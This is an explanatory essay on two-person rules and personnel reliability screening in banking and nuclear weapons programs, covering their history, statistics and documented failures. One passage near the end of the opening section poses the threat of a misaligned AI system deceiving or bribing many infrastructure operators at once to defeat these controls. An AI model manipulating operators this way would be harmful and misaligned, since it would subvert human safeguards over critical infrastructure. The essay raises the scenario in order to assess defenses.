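# Two-person rules and personnel reliability programs as defenses against bribed, coerced or manipulated operators

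## What two-person control and reliability screening are meant to stop

Under two-person control, or the two-person rule, nobody can reach a protected thing or carry out a protected act alone. Banks use it on vaults that open only when two employees each supply a key or part of a combination. Nuclear forces use it where people handle, maintain or prepare to fire a weapon. It is usually combined with reliability screening, in which an organization investigates people before they start work and keeps watching them afterward. The US Defense Department screens people with nuclear weapons duties through its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). The Energy Department runs a counterpart for its own nuclear sites, the Human Reliability Program (HRP).

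Fences, guards and passwords keep strangers out, but they do little about people who need access to do their jobs. An insider is anyone with authorized access or knowledge who could use it to do harm, willingly or not. This includes a clerk who is tricked into giving a code to an impostor as well as one who sells it.

### Insiders and chokepoints

The harm an insider can do depends on their job. A critical operator is someone whose own physical or procedural action is needed to run, stop or damage an essential facility, such as a power station or a waterworks. A chokepoint is a place in an infrastructure system where little can happen without a few particular people.

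*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice written for the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, describes how a network administrator, Terry Childs, shut San Francisco's city government out of its computer network for weeks in 2008. Childs alone held the keys to the network. Even in jail he at first refused to give them up, and he eventually gave them directly to the mayor. A second keyholder able to act alone would have prevented this, but that person could also have shut the government out.

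Trusted people can cause harm for different reasons. A malicious insider wants the harm itself, or something that requires it, such as revenge or a stolen asset. A bribed insider acts for money and may have nothing against the employer. A coerced insider acts out of fear for themselves or their family. A deceived insider believes they are doing the job properly, so they have no guilty secret for a colleague or an investigator to discover. An ill insider may have lost their judgment or their will to live. The co-pilot who locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015 was suicidal, yet Pedersen notes that the airline group's records listed him as fully fit to fly.

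These differences matter because a background check examines a person's past. It can reveal debts, convictions or earlier dishonesty, which bear on malice and bribery, but it reveals much less about whether someone will later threaten or fool an honest employee.

### How the control works

Pedersen asks what threatens the asset, how two-person control should fit that threat, and how the organization can know that the people who share control are guarding their own access against misuse.

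The threat depends on who wants the asset and what resources they can use to get it. Pedersen compares a petty thief, who has burglary tools and some crude trickery, with a state, which has time, money and national resources but will not use them for petty theft. Pedersen surveyed eight industries, including casinos, drug manufacturing, aviation and nuclear weapons, and found that the outside threats varied widely. The insider was the only threat all eight shared.

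Designers fitting a control to a threat can rely on equipment or on people's conduct. An engineered control builds the need for two people into hardware or software. The simplest example is a safe with two locks. In the silos of the Titan II, an American Cold War missile, designers placed the two launch switches too far apart for one person to work both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*).

Software can do the same job with numbers. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to split a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it, while *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing. With 20 shares and a threshold of eight, for example, seven holders working together learn nothing about the secret. However, any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block access by refusing to take part. In a safe with two locks and one key for each, *n* and *k* are both two, so either keyholder can keep it shut.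 With three shares and a threshold of two, no one person can open the safe or keep it shut.

A procedural control depends on people doing what the rules require. Pedersen describes one that a security consultant recommended to credit unions for opening a branch in the morning. One employee goes in alone, locks the door and looks around while a colleague watches from outside and stays on the phone with them. The first employee then comes out and gives an all-clear sign. The procedure protects this employee from a robber waiting inside because the employee cannot open the vault without the colleague, so coercion would not help the robber. If the employee does not come out within a set time, the colleague calls the police.

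A second person who does not understand the work is a poor safeguard, so the US Air Force designates no-lone zones, which nobody may occupy without another authorized person who can see and understand what is going on. Each person in the zone must know the task and be able to quickly detect an incorrect or unlawful act. A 1979 report on nuclear security sponsored by a Navy weapons center called only for a "two-man rule" on access. Pedersen did not find the knowledge requirement in that report and treats it as a real change, because a second person's presence alone was no longer enough.

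Organizations forbid the two people to share keys, codes or details of the safeguards with anyone who has no need to know, and try to choose people who will obey. The checks range from a look at past employment to a full investigation of a person's finances, criminal record, mental health and social ties. Someone must also vet the people who do the vetting, and someone else must vet them. Pedersen quotes the Latin question about who will guard the guardians and concedes that one can pursue it without end.

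Pedersen also points out that the early documents on dual control call for employees of honesty, integrity, prudence and intelligence but include no practices for helping an honest person withstand a threat to life or family. Robbers have since defeated dual control at banks with such threats.

### From bank vaults to warheads

The two-person rule is about a century older than the Cold War, to which popular accounts often trace it. In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway carried gold from London toward Paris in safes that each had two locks. The company kept the keys apart, in London and at the port of Folkestone, so that nobody could open a safe on the train between the two. Thieves still stole part of a £12,000 shipment on that stretch, using copied keys and the help of two railway insiders. The locks worked as intended, and Pedersen attributes the loss to how staff handled the keys, one of which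 they kept in an unlocked cupboard.

The fuller early record comes from safe-deposit companies, which began renting locked boxes to the American public in the 1860s. In 1878 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania found that the Safe Deposit Company of Pittsburgh had failed to take ordinary care of the box rented by a customer named Pollock, which someone with a key had emptied. The company had promised, among other things, to protect the box from its own dishonest employees. Legal writers discussed the case over the next two decades, but an 1895 article in the *Harvard Law Review* that praised the strength of modern vaults considered only outside thieves.

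In September 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained to a meeting in New York that safe deposit attendants often took boxes out and put them back "handling both keys", sometimes with the customer out of sight. The committee advised companies never to keep a key to a rented box and never to leave an open vault unattended. It also recommended that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed the vault, and that someone other than the employee who wound the time lock check the hour set on it. By 1914 the National Safe Deposit Company could argue in court, in an inheritance tax dispute, that its boxes opened only by the joint act of customer and company.

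The bankers were worried about lawsuits at least as much as theft. If a customer claimed that jewelry had vanished, a company wanted to be able to show that no employee could have opened the box alone. The second person was partly a witness, who protected the customer from a dishonest employee and an honest employee from suspicion.

How the practice passed from banks to weapons is unclear. Pedersen suggests that other industries copied the banks, but offers this as a theory and has no documents from between 1914 and 1962 to support it. The earliest military document on two-person control that Pedersen found is a presidential memorandum of June 1962.

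Officials were concerned about unauthorized use before that memorandum. On October 15, 1958, Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, issued a study of the risk of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation. He proposed putting locks on the weapons and adding more sensors to keep a warhead from firing outside authorized use. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"*, describe the study as a key document in the history of nuclear safety.

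In the same year an American master sergeant at RAF Sculthorpe, an air base in Norfolk, England, locked himself in a building with a pistol. Accounts conflict over what he threatened to do. According to Hansard (1962), the official record of the British Parliament, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons that the man had suffered from delusions, stayed in a shed for eight hours and threatened to kill himself. Macmillan said the building held some explosive but no fissionable material, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. Tom Driberg and Michael Foot, the two members who had raised the matter, challenged him. Driberg said the American authorities had reportedly admitted that the sergeant threatened to destroy an atomic or nuclear device. Foot said recent American statements contradicted the government's account "in almost every particular", but Macmillan stood by it.

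Nothing in that exchange links Sculthorpe to a particular change in American rules, so it serves as an example of the danger the two-person rule addresses, though it may have helped bring the rule about. But the sergeant closely fits the kind of person American planners had in mind by 1962. A paper by the science adviser Jerome Wiesner, attached to President Kennedy's memorandum of that June, discussed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from using a warhead. The first of the four aims Wiesner listed was to safeguard weapons against "an individual psychotic".

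The locks themselves came to use two-person control. When a crew changed the code on some of them, two men each set half, so neither knew the whole code. A later Brookings Institution study, which Pedersen cites, dates the idea of such locks to 1958 and describes early versions with two combinations. The practice is therefore probably a few years older than the written records of it.

### One bad insider at a time

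The Air Force's stated goal for the rule, which Wellerstein quotes, is to keep "a lone individual" from doing anything incorrect or unauthorized to a nuclear weapon. The rule is therefore designed to stop one bad insider at a time. It works when the second person is honest, alert and free to object. By itself, it does not protect against collusion, where two or more insiders knowingly work together to defeat a control.

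Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built a computer system in which a change takes effect only if two administrators each make the same change separately. In an experiment, they asked users to plant a backdoor, and the system caught every attempt because no two users had chosen the same method. Two administrators who agreed on a method beforehand would have got through, and Pedersen says the system by itself does not protect against colluding administrators.

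If each of two operators independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that both are compromised that year is one in a million. If the two chances are correlated, the chance for both is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance for each operator and *r* is the correlation. A correlation of 0.1 raises one in a million to about one in ten thousand, a hundredfold increase, even though neither operator is individually more likely to be compromised. (The figures are illustrative; nobody has measured them.) When several insiders fail together because of a shared cause, whether or not they conspire, the failure is called correlated compromise.

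Nuclear planners also considered groups. Wiesner's other aims included preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis and making a weapon useless to an organized group that seized it. A second person in the room would not address those dangers, which called for locks on the weapon. It was reasonable to design the two-person rule around one insider at a time, because a human recruiter has limited hours and every additional approach is another chance that somebody reports it.

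A capable AI system might not have the same limits. It could hold many conversations at once, so it might approach both members of a pair, or pairs at many sites, on the same day. A criminal group or a state might direct it, or it might be misaligned, pursuing aims its makers and users did not intend. Would two-person control and reliability screening still protect power, water and industrial sites against an adversary that could deceive or pay many of their operators at once?

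## The case that layered human controls work: nuclear weapons practice

The American nuclear force has used screening and two-person control together for more than half a century. Defenders of this combination argue that no layer has to be perfect as long as the same fault does not get through all of them. Screening keeps out most unsuitable people, and supervisors and colleagues catch many of those who change after they arrive. Anyone they miss still works beside a second person, and if both are compromised, they still face coded locks, guards and other crews.

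### Choosing the people

The Department of Defense sets out the PRP's rules in its manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which it last amended in May 2022. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), by a former Army counterintelligence agent, still treated the manual as in force in September 2025.

Commanders may create only as many PRP posts as the mission requires, which limits how many people they have to trust. The certifying official, the commander or manager who decides whether a person may hold a PRP post, reviews the list of posts every year. Each post is either critical or controlled. People in critical posts have both access to a weapon and technical knowledge of it, can help cause a launch, or handle the codes. People in controlled posts have access without technical knowledge, or guard the weapons and the entrances.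 For example, a missile crew member holds a critical post, and a crane operator who moves weapons holds a controlled one. The unit's cooks and clerks need no certification because they have no access.

"Technical knowledge" here means knowledge that would let someone deliberately arm, disable or degrade a weapon in a way that could go unnoticed during normal work. Critical posts therefore include those where a colleague might not recognize misconduct. Someone watched by certified people does not count as having access if those people could detect an unauthorized act. The number of people who need screening thus depends on how well others can observe them.

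A candidate for a critical post must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance, and a candidate for a controlled post must be eligible for a Secret clearance. The background investigation should normally be no more than five years old, and investigators repeat it every five years. A medical officer reviews the candidate's health records and reports anything that bears on reliability to the certifying official, who also reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person, separately from any routine briefing for newcomers. Members also take drug tests, and those in certain command and control posts face random polygraph examinations about espionage.

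The certifying official then makes what the Department of Defense calls a common sense judgment of the whole person. Some warning signs bear directly on bribery and coercion. Heavy debts may tempt someone to break the law for money, and unexplained wealth may mean that they already have. A secret that would ruin someone's reputation leaves them open to blackmail. Certain circumstances can excuse each warning sign, such as a divorce or medical emergency that led to the debts. A few findings disqualify a person automatically, among them drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks, and the loss of a security clearance.

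ClearanceJobs notes that these factors resemble the security clearance guidelines but leave out foreign influence and outside activities. The clearance investigation therefore has to detect most signs of a foreign approach. Investigators repeat it only every five years, so colleagues and records checks have to detect signs that appear in between.

If a unit needs someone before their background investigation is finished, the certifying official can grant an interim certification. Staff mark this on the entry lists so that guards can see it. Supervisors may not put two people with interim certification together in a two-person team, so each must work with someone whose investigation is complete.

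### Watching them and taking them out

Continuous evaluation checks members' records and behavior, on and off duty, between formal reinvestigations. Members agree to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records. They must also report anything about themselves or another member that might affect reliability. This reporting duty is important to the defenders' case because a colleague who sees someone every day may notice drinking, despair or sudden wealth years before an investigator would.

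The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires all military members to take a drug test every calendar year. They must also report medical or mental health treatment that could affect their reliability, including treatment off base or by video. When someone has been away from supervision for more than 60 days, on leave or deployment, staff screen their records for that period and the certifying official interviews them before they return to nuclear duty. Failing to report a problem may itself call a member's reliability into question.

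If a colleague reports that a weapons technician has talked about suicide, for example, the certifying official must suspend the technician until a mental health assessment is complete. Suspension takes the technician off PRP duties without starting a case against them. It can last up to three months at first, and the official can extend it three months at a time, up to a year in total. If the official concludes that the technician no longer meets the standards, the next step is decertification, or removal from the PRP. The official must give the technician written reasons within 15 working days. A higher-level reviewing official then examines the case, may question the doctor and the technician, and must report a conclusion within another 15 working days. If the reviewing official approves the decertification, it goes on the technician's permanent record.

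Decertified people can return to the program if the reason for their decertification no longer exists. The head of the military service or agency must approve, and the candidate must repeat the initial screening. Someone removed for an alcohol use disorder must first complete treatment, strictly follow an aftercare program for a year and receive a favorable psychological evaluation.

Officials can act on a doubt more easily because suspension does little harm. Air Force policy also treats loss of certification as neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline, which gives people less reason to hide a problem, though they may still fear for their careers. According to ClearanceJobs, the Army and Navy let members rebut a loss of certification in writing, and the Navy also allows an appeal. Air Force members can only ask a higher authority to reconsider.

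### The Energy Department's program

The Department of Energy created the HRP in 2004 by merging two earlier programs. It covers people who work with nuclear explosives or have access to the most sensitive quantities of weapons-usable material, and those who guard or transport either. The current regulation, eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*, differs from the PRP mainly in its timetable.

A PRP certification normally lasts until the person leaves the post or is decertified, but an HRP certification lapses unless the department renews it within 12 months. Each renewal includes a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a check of the security file. A psychologist interviews every member each year and gives a standardized test at entry and every three years after that. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) listed standardized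 psychological testing among the improvements the PRP lacked, and the PRP manual still does not routinely require it.

HRP members also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and must report for a test within two hours of being notified. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see the site's medical staff in person before returning to normal duties. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must remove them immediately, bar them, even under escort, from the areas that hold the material, and notify management within 24 hours. Temporary removal alone is not grounds for stopping someone's pay. One of the warning signs is "the appearance of being under unusual stress", which might be the only visible sign that someone is threatening an employee. If doubt remains about a person's eligibility, officials must decide against that person.

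Before adding a position to the HRP, managers must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the addition unnecessary, and must use those controls where feasible.

The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May of that year, would have made the HRP regulation lapse after five years unless the department renewed it. The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after critical comments, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). An identical proposal was still pending then.

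### Two people at the weapon and in the capsule

When a team works on a nuclear weapon, an entry controller in a reliability program checks each member against an authorization list. The work area is a no-lone zone, where no one may be alone, and everyone in it has passed the program's screening. A technician who wanted to tamper with a weapon would therefore have to get past a trained observer whom a certifying official had judged reliable.

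The launch crews of the Minuteman, the American land-based missile, work under a longer chain of controls. According to public accounts, two officers share an underground capsule containing a safe with two locks, and each knows the combination to only one. The safe holds the launch keys and the authenticators, the secret codes the crew uses to check that an order is genuine. As in the Titan II silos, one person cannot work both launch switches.

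In normal conditions, two officers acting together cannot complete a launch from their own capsule. According to Abrams, four officers in two separate capsules of the same squadron must each decide to launch, even after the authorization code has arrived. Any other capsule can send an "inhibit" command.

A Minuteman squadron has five capsules. If any two could launch and the others could only decline to join, as in the secret-sharing scheme described earlier, it would take four refusals to prevent a launch. The inhibit command lets a single crew object if it thinks something is wrong. Even with this safeguard, the squadron can launch on a valid order after losing several capsules.

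### What the removal figures mean

Abrams, a researcher at Stanford University, assembled the Defense Department's annual PRP reports for 1975 to 1990. The program shrank by almost half over the period, probably because the military had fewer weapons and storage sites and was replacing some guards with electronic surveillance. The share of people removed each year also fell.

| Year | People in the PRP | Removed that year | Share removed |
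|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Commanders decertified about 66,000 people over the 16 years. Drug abuse was the largest cause (30 percent), followed by mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable (20 percent) and courts-martial, serious convictions or contempt for the law (16 percent). Poor attitude accounted for 15 percent, alcohol abuse for 11 percent and negligence for 8 percent.

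The PRP's removals can be read as evidence that its screening worked. Every year commanders found thousands of people who no longer met the standard and took them away from the weapons. The fall in the removal rate is consistent with this reading. Abrams found no evidence that supervision had become laxer, and attributed most of the decline to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the whole military adopted in 1981. The share of military respondents who had used drugs in the previous 30 days fell from 27 percent in a 1980 survey to about 14 percent by 1985. The PRP therefore had fewer drug users to remove, though much of the credit belongs to the military-wide policy.

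The list can also be read unfavorably, because everyone on it had already passed the first screen. Abrams concluded from the 1990 figures that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. Commanders also missed some people, including certified men at the Bangor submarine base in Washington state who killed others or themselves in 1989 and 1990.

Abrams infers too much from the 1,900. That figure counts people removed during a year, while the number present at any one time depends on how long each served after becoming unsuitable. If the average was six months, about 950 of the people later removed would have been serving while unsuitable on a given day, plus an unknown number who were never caught. A poor attitude or a positive marijuana test also does not show that someone was unstable in the way that matters most around a warhead.

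The removal rate alone does not show how well the program caught unsuitable people, because it is the share of people who were unsuitable multiplied by the chance of catching each one. A rate of 2.9 percent could mean that about 3.2 percent were unsuitable and commanders caught nine in ten of them, or that 29 percent were unsuitable and commanders caught one in ten. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to independently re-examine a random sample of certified people and count the unsuitable ones the program had missed.

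The figures show that screening people only once, before they started, would not have been enough. Each year, supervisors found that 3 to 5 percent of the people who had passed the initial screening should no longer hold their positions. But most were removed for problems that are ordinary in a large, young workforce. None of the categories counts people who took a bribe, gave in to a threat or fell for a deception, so the figures offer almost no evidence on whether the PRP would catch someone recruited by an outsider.

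More recent public totals are hard to find, although the services still send the Pentagon a report each February listing the number of people certified and the number removed for each cause. Even if those reports were published, their figures would not be directly comparable with Abrams's, because the Department of the Air Force now handles its security forces under a separate reliability program.

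### The argument from the record

Defenders of the system can also cite its record. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* by Ahn, Davydov and colleagues (2015), found that in 70 years no nuclear warhead had detonated by accident and nobody had launched a nuclear weapon without authority. Rowan quotes a former Air Force chief of staff who called the chance of a missile launch without the president's authorization "as close to zero as anything I can imagine".

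The record on insiders is better than the record on other nuclear dangers. Rowan knew of no close call involving an unauthorized launch, but accidents and false alarms have come much closer to disaster. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a single switch kept one from detonating. In 1979 a training tape looked like a massive Soviet attack. Two former defense secretaries, Robert McNamara and William Perry, have stressed how much luck helped the world avoid nuclear war. Two-person control does little against a false alarm, because a crew that received a valid order based on a mistake would be following procedure by carrying it out.

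However, a clean record alone cannot show that the risk is very low. If the chance of an unauthorized launch or detonation were a constant 4.2 percent a year, the chance of 70 years without one would still be about one in 20 (0.958^70 ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore enough to rule out a rate of one every decade, but not one every 25 years or so. Confidence in a much lower risk has to come from knowing how the weapons and procedures work.

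The number of attempts matters even more, because controls that no one has tried to defeat are unproven, however long they have been in place. If ten insiders had made serious attempts and the controls had stopped them all, the chance of failure on each attempt could still be as high as 26 percent, by the same one-in-20 standard. The public record contains no such series of attempts. The controls may plausibly deter people from trying, and commanders may remove some potential attackers before they form a plan, but no one could distinguish either effect from a simple lack of people who wanted to set off a nuclear weapon.

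It is also hard to tell which safeguard has prevented unauthorized launches. The best evidence for the human safeguards comes from submarines. When Abrams wrote in 1991, the Navy had no permissive action links on its submarine missiles, so a captain and several officers acting together could physically have launched one without a code from outside. The main barrier was the need for several people to cooperate, and no crew is known to have launched a missile without authorization.

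The experience of France and Britain makes it harder to credit special screening with preventing unauthorized launches. Abrams reported that France re-examined its nuclear personnel twice a year, while Britain screened them no more than other members of its armed forces and had no permissive action links either. Neither country has had a known unauthorized launch. Their arsenals were far smaller than the American one, so less could go wrong, but their records give no sign that France's more demanding program was safer.

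Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the risk of events that have never happened. They break a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. Rowan warns that the result may be too low if the failures are correlated, like those of the paired operators described earlier, and that subtle correlations are hard to identify. The estimates also leave out any route to disaster that the analysts failed to imagine, and may not adequately account for human error and judgment. The US National Academies advised against relying on the method to improve security at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites.

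Correlated failures also weaken the case for layers. A certifying official, a supervisor and a partner each have a chance to notice that a technician is in trouble. But if they all work in a unit where people cover for one another, or where losing a technician means the job does not get done, all three may ignore the signs for the same reason.

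## The case that they fail for ordinary reasons

The American scholars Abrams, Matthew Bunn, Scott Sagan and Lloyd Dumas argue that screening and two-person control decay even without a clever adversary. They worry less about the written rules than about how people treat them after years without a problem. Bunn and Sagan study nuclear security at Harvard and Stanford, and Dumas is a political economist at the University of Texas at Dallas.

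*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from nuclear sites, armies, intelligence agencies, banks and bodyguard teams. The cases were chosen because something had gone wrong, so they can show how protection fails but not how often. Bunn and Sagan think serious insider threats may well be rare in nuclear security.

### Trust in a screened elite

Diamond mines and casinos assume that some of their employees will steal. Intelligence agencies and many nuclear organizations instead tell their staff that they belong to a loyal, carefully chosen elite. This is good for morale, but managers may come to believe that only other organizations have insider problems. Screening can strengthen this belief, because every employee has passed it.

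In 1984, after Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ordered a crackdown on Sikh separatists, she and her family received death threats. Her security staff put more guards around her house to stop outside attackers. Some officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. That October two Sikh guards, one of them her longtime favorite, shot her dead. Gandhi had a respectable reason to refuse, and the proposal would have moved loyal guards too. The more basic mistake was that the officer in charge of her security had not imagined an attack from inside the house.

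A long, clean record can also be a misleading sign of reliability. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee at a Russian plant in Podolsk for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

### Warning signs that go no further

Continuous evaluation relies heavily on colleagues to speak up, and at the Bangor submarine base they sometimes did not. In 1989 the base had about 5,000 servicemen, including 1,024 in the PRP who were responsible for some 1,700 nuclear weapons. Abrams describes four certified men with ties to the base who killed themselves or others within about a year.

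In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine shot himself on duty in a guard tower at the weapons facility. In July a technician on the submarine *Alaska* murdered an elderly couple in their home. He was one of the crew members who would carry out an order to fire the submarine's 24 missiles. In August police arrested a commander who had stabbed two people to death. He had served at Bangor and by then headed a reserve unit in Oregon. The following January a technician on the submarine *Michigan* shot dead two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself.

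Recent reviews of these men had found nothing that might have led to their decertification. Yet the Marine had talked for weeks about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who died in Vietnam. Abrams says he would have lost his certification if anyone had reported this behavior. Nobody had told the *Michigan* technician's superiors that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun or claimed to have been a trained assassin. The Navy learned this when it investigated him after his death.

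In those two cases the PRP's reporting duty could have worked if people had followed it. With the *Alaska* technician, there may have been nothing for a colleague or a doctor to notice, since the Navy reviewed his records and reported no problem with his screening. Better reporting would not help against someone like that, and only the second person and the physical controls could stop him. Abrams chose an unusually bad year at one base, and he describes no attempt by any of the four to misuse a weapon.

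After the killings, the base commander and the chief of naval operations both ordered reviews of the PRP. Abrams doubted that the reviews would lead to fundamental change.

People can also stay silent when the signs are far more obvious. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years. The political scientist Amy Zegart, who studied the case, described it in *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion with Bunn and Sagan recorded by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Several people had reported Hasan to superiors, and two had called him a ticking time bomb. His work was also poor, and he sometimes didn't answer the phone when he was on call.

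Zegart found that most of the people who let this pass had understandable reasons. The Army was short of psychiatrists during two wars. Removing an officer took a lot of time, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. The forms that decided promotions were mostly yes-or-no boxes, with no room for a warning. Commanders kept fuller notes locally but threw them away when an officer changed posts.

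Moving Hasan was also the easiest way for his superiors to get rid of the problem. The officer who assigned him to Fort Hood told a colleague there, "You're getting our worst." "Packaged for export" is soldiers' term for giving a poor performer good reviews so that another command will take them.

The PRP had closed part of this gap by 1991. Abrams reports that anyone who moved to a new certifying official needed a new interview, and that staff had to screen transferred records again. These steps help only if somebody at the old post wrote the problem down.

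Bunn and Sagan use the case of Sharif Mobley to argue that nuclear plants could also miss someone as open as Hasan. Mobley did maintenance and carried supplies at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008: Salem-Hope Creek, Peach Bottom, Limerick, Calvert Cliffs and Three Mile Island. He had unescorted access to the plants' protected areas, but not to their vital areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told some fellow union members, "We are brothers in the union, but if a holy war comes, look out." The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of his fellow union members did.

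In March 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested Mobley over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, and he was accused of shooting a guard while trying to escape. Bunn and Sagan do not suggest that he harmed any of the plants. Coworkers may have taken the remark as a joke, and most people who say such things never act on them. But the reporting system depends on coworkers passing on such remarks so that someone with more information can judge them.

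Employees can also be blamed for reporting a colleague. Bunn told the panel about an employee at Y-12, the Energy Department's uranium plant in Tennessee, who reported that a coworker with a rare skill had begun acting strangely. Managers kept the coworker away from the uranium for a couple of weeks while they investigated. The boss then complained that the report had deprived the organization of the coworker's skills and put the work weeks behind. The delay also affected the rest of the unit, who knew which employee had made the report. Bunn was sure that this employee would never report anyone again.

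### Rules, boredom and routine

Time spent on security procedures leaves people less time for work that might earn them a promotion. Bunn and Sagan report that guards at American and Russian nuclear sites have slept on duty, and have switched off intrusion detectors because they were tired of false alarms. Some patrolled with no ammunition in their guns, apparently because shift managers wanted to avoid an accidental shot. At one Russian site, staff had propped open a security door and left it open while American auditors photographed it.

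Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, argues that dedicated workers are often the ones who defeat a safeguard. They prop open a locked door that slows them down because finishing the job on time is a certain benefit, while the danger is remote. If this is right, screening for loyalty and diligence will not remove the problem and might select for the people who cause it.

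In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12 and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms on the way. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had stopped checking the alarms. Heavily armed guards inside the building heard hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work. The protesters were outsiders, but an insider would have met the same inattention and known about it in advance.

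Security tests can also decay. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general found that the contractor guarding Y-12 had been cheating in mock attacks for many years. Its managers told the guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target and how many there would be. The guards' scores were "outstanding", and the contractor collected $2.2 million in bonuses. The scores made the site look much safer than it was. Still, Bunn and Sagan say that staff at nuclear power plants do not routinely violate security procedures.

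Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, observes that guarding weapons, watching a radar screen and sitting in a missile silo are dull jobs in which lapses usually have no consequences. A guard can be drunk or daydreaming on most nights without anyone finding out, and nobody can know in advance which night will matter. Dumas recounts press reports from the late 1970s that guards at an Army depot in Utah that stored nerve gas raced their vehicles and played marathon card games, and that arsonists burned down an old railroad station on the site while the night shift was playing poker. Some people also drink to get through dull shifts. In surveys that Abrams cites, about 10 percent of military personnel reported drinking during work hours or immediately before.

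Habit protects bored people from many mistakes, but it can cause others when something changes. In the 1980s a British fighter pilot on an exercise over West Germany forgot that he was carrying live missiles, followed the routine of eight years of training flights, and shot down another British aircraft. Familiarity with danger also makes people careless. Workers at a Japanese nuclear fuel plant routinely followed an improper procedure that used buckets. In 1999 they put almost seven times the proper amount of uranium into a tank and caused what was then Japan's worst nuclear accident.

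Honest mistakes bear on the threat from bribed or coerced insiders too, because two-person control depends on the second person paying enough attention to notice a problem and object. In 2007, for example, a flight from Minot, an Air Force base in North Dakota, carried nuclear weapons that nobody knew were aboard.

Dumas therefore argues that requiring a group to act together does not remove human fallibility. Groups bring other problems, such as groupthink, in which members suppress doubts to keep the group in agreement. Members may also protect one another. In the 2014 test-cheating scandal at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, missile officers covered for their peers, even though the PRP depends on people in their position to report each other.

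In the extreme case, a deluded leader draws sane followers into the delusion. Dumas considers this unlikely in the armed forces but worries about missile submarines, where a captain controls the lives of a crew cut off from the outside world for months. Requiring several people to cooperate would give little protection if the captain were deluded.

Bad news also tends not to reach the top of a hierarchy. Frank Rowsome, a senior safety expert at the Energy Department, wrote a dissenting report largely about Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American nuclear weapons. According to Dumas, Rowsome said that two of the six safety-review leaders he had recently worked under wanted to please their managers with good news and had taken steps to curtail the reviews.

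### When adding people makes things worse

Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at American nuclear sites, as experts had urged Congress to do after the attacks of September 11, 2001, could make the sites less secure. Engineers add spare parts so that a machine keeps working when one part fails, and a second guard is meant to cover for an inattentive one in the same way. Sagan gave three reasons why such redundancy might not work with people.

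Sagan's first reason was that an added part can bring down the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Suppose, for illustration, that a plane can fly on one engine, and that on each flight an engine has a 1 percent chance of stopping and a 0.01 percent chance of a fire that destroys the plane. With *n* engines, the chance of losing the plane is roughly 0.01^*n* + 0.0001*n*. This is about 1 percent with one engine and 0.03 percent with two. A third engine brings no improvement, and a fourth raises the risk to 0.04 percent, because by then almost all the danger comes from fire. An extra guard can likewise add risk, because that guard may be helping the attackers.

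This argument is strongest where each added person can do serious harm alone, as an armed guard can. It applies less to two-person control, where an added person still cannot act alone.

Sagan's next reason, social shirking, applies to both. People do less when they think others will do the work. Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in reviews, but it crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. In the Hasan case, two FBI-led counterterrorism task forces each believed the other was watching the psychiatrist's messages to a terrorist leader. Neither was, and 16 further messages went unread.

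Shirking can cancel nearly all the benefit of a second person. If one technician working alone would catch 90 percent of improper acts, two equally careful and independent technicians would miss only 1 percent. But if each relies on the other and catches only 70 percent, the pair will miss 9 percent, barely less than the 10 percent that one careful technician would miss alone.

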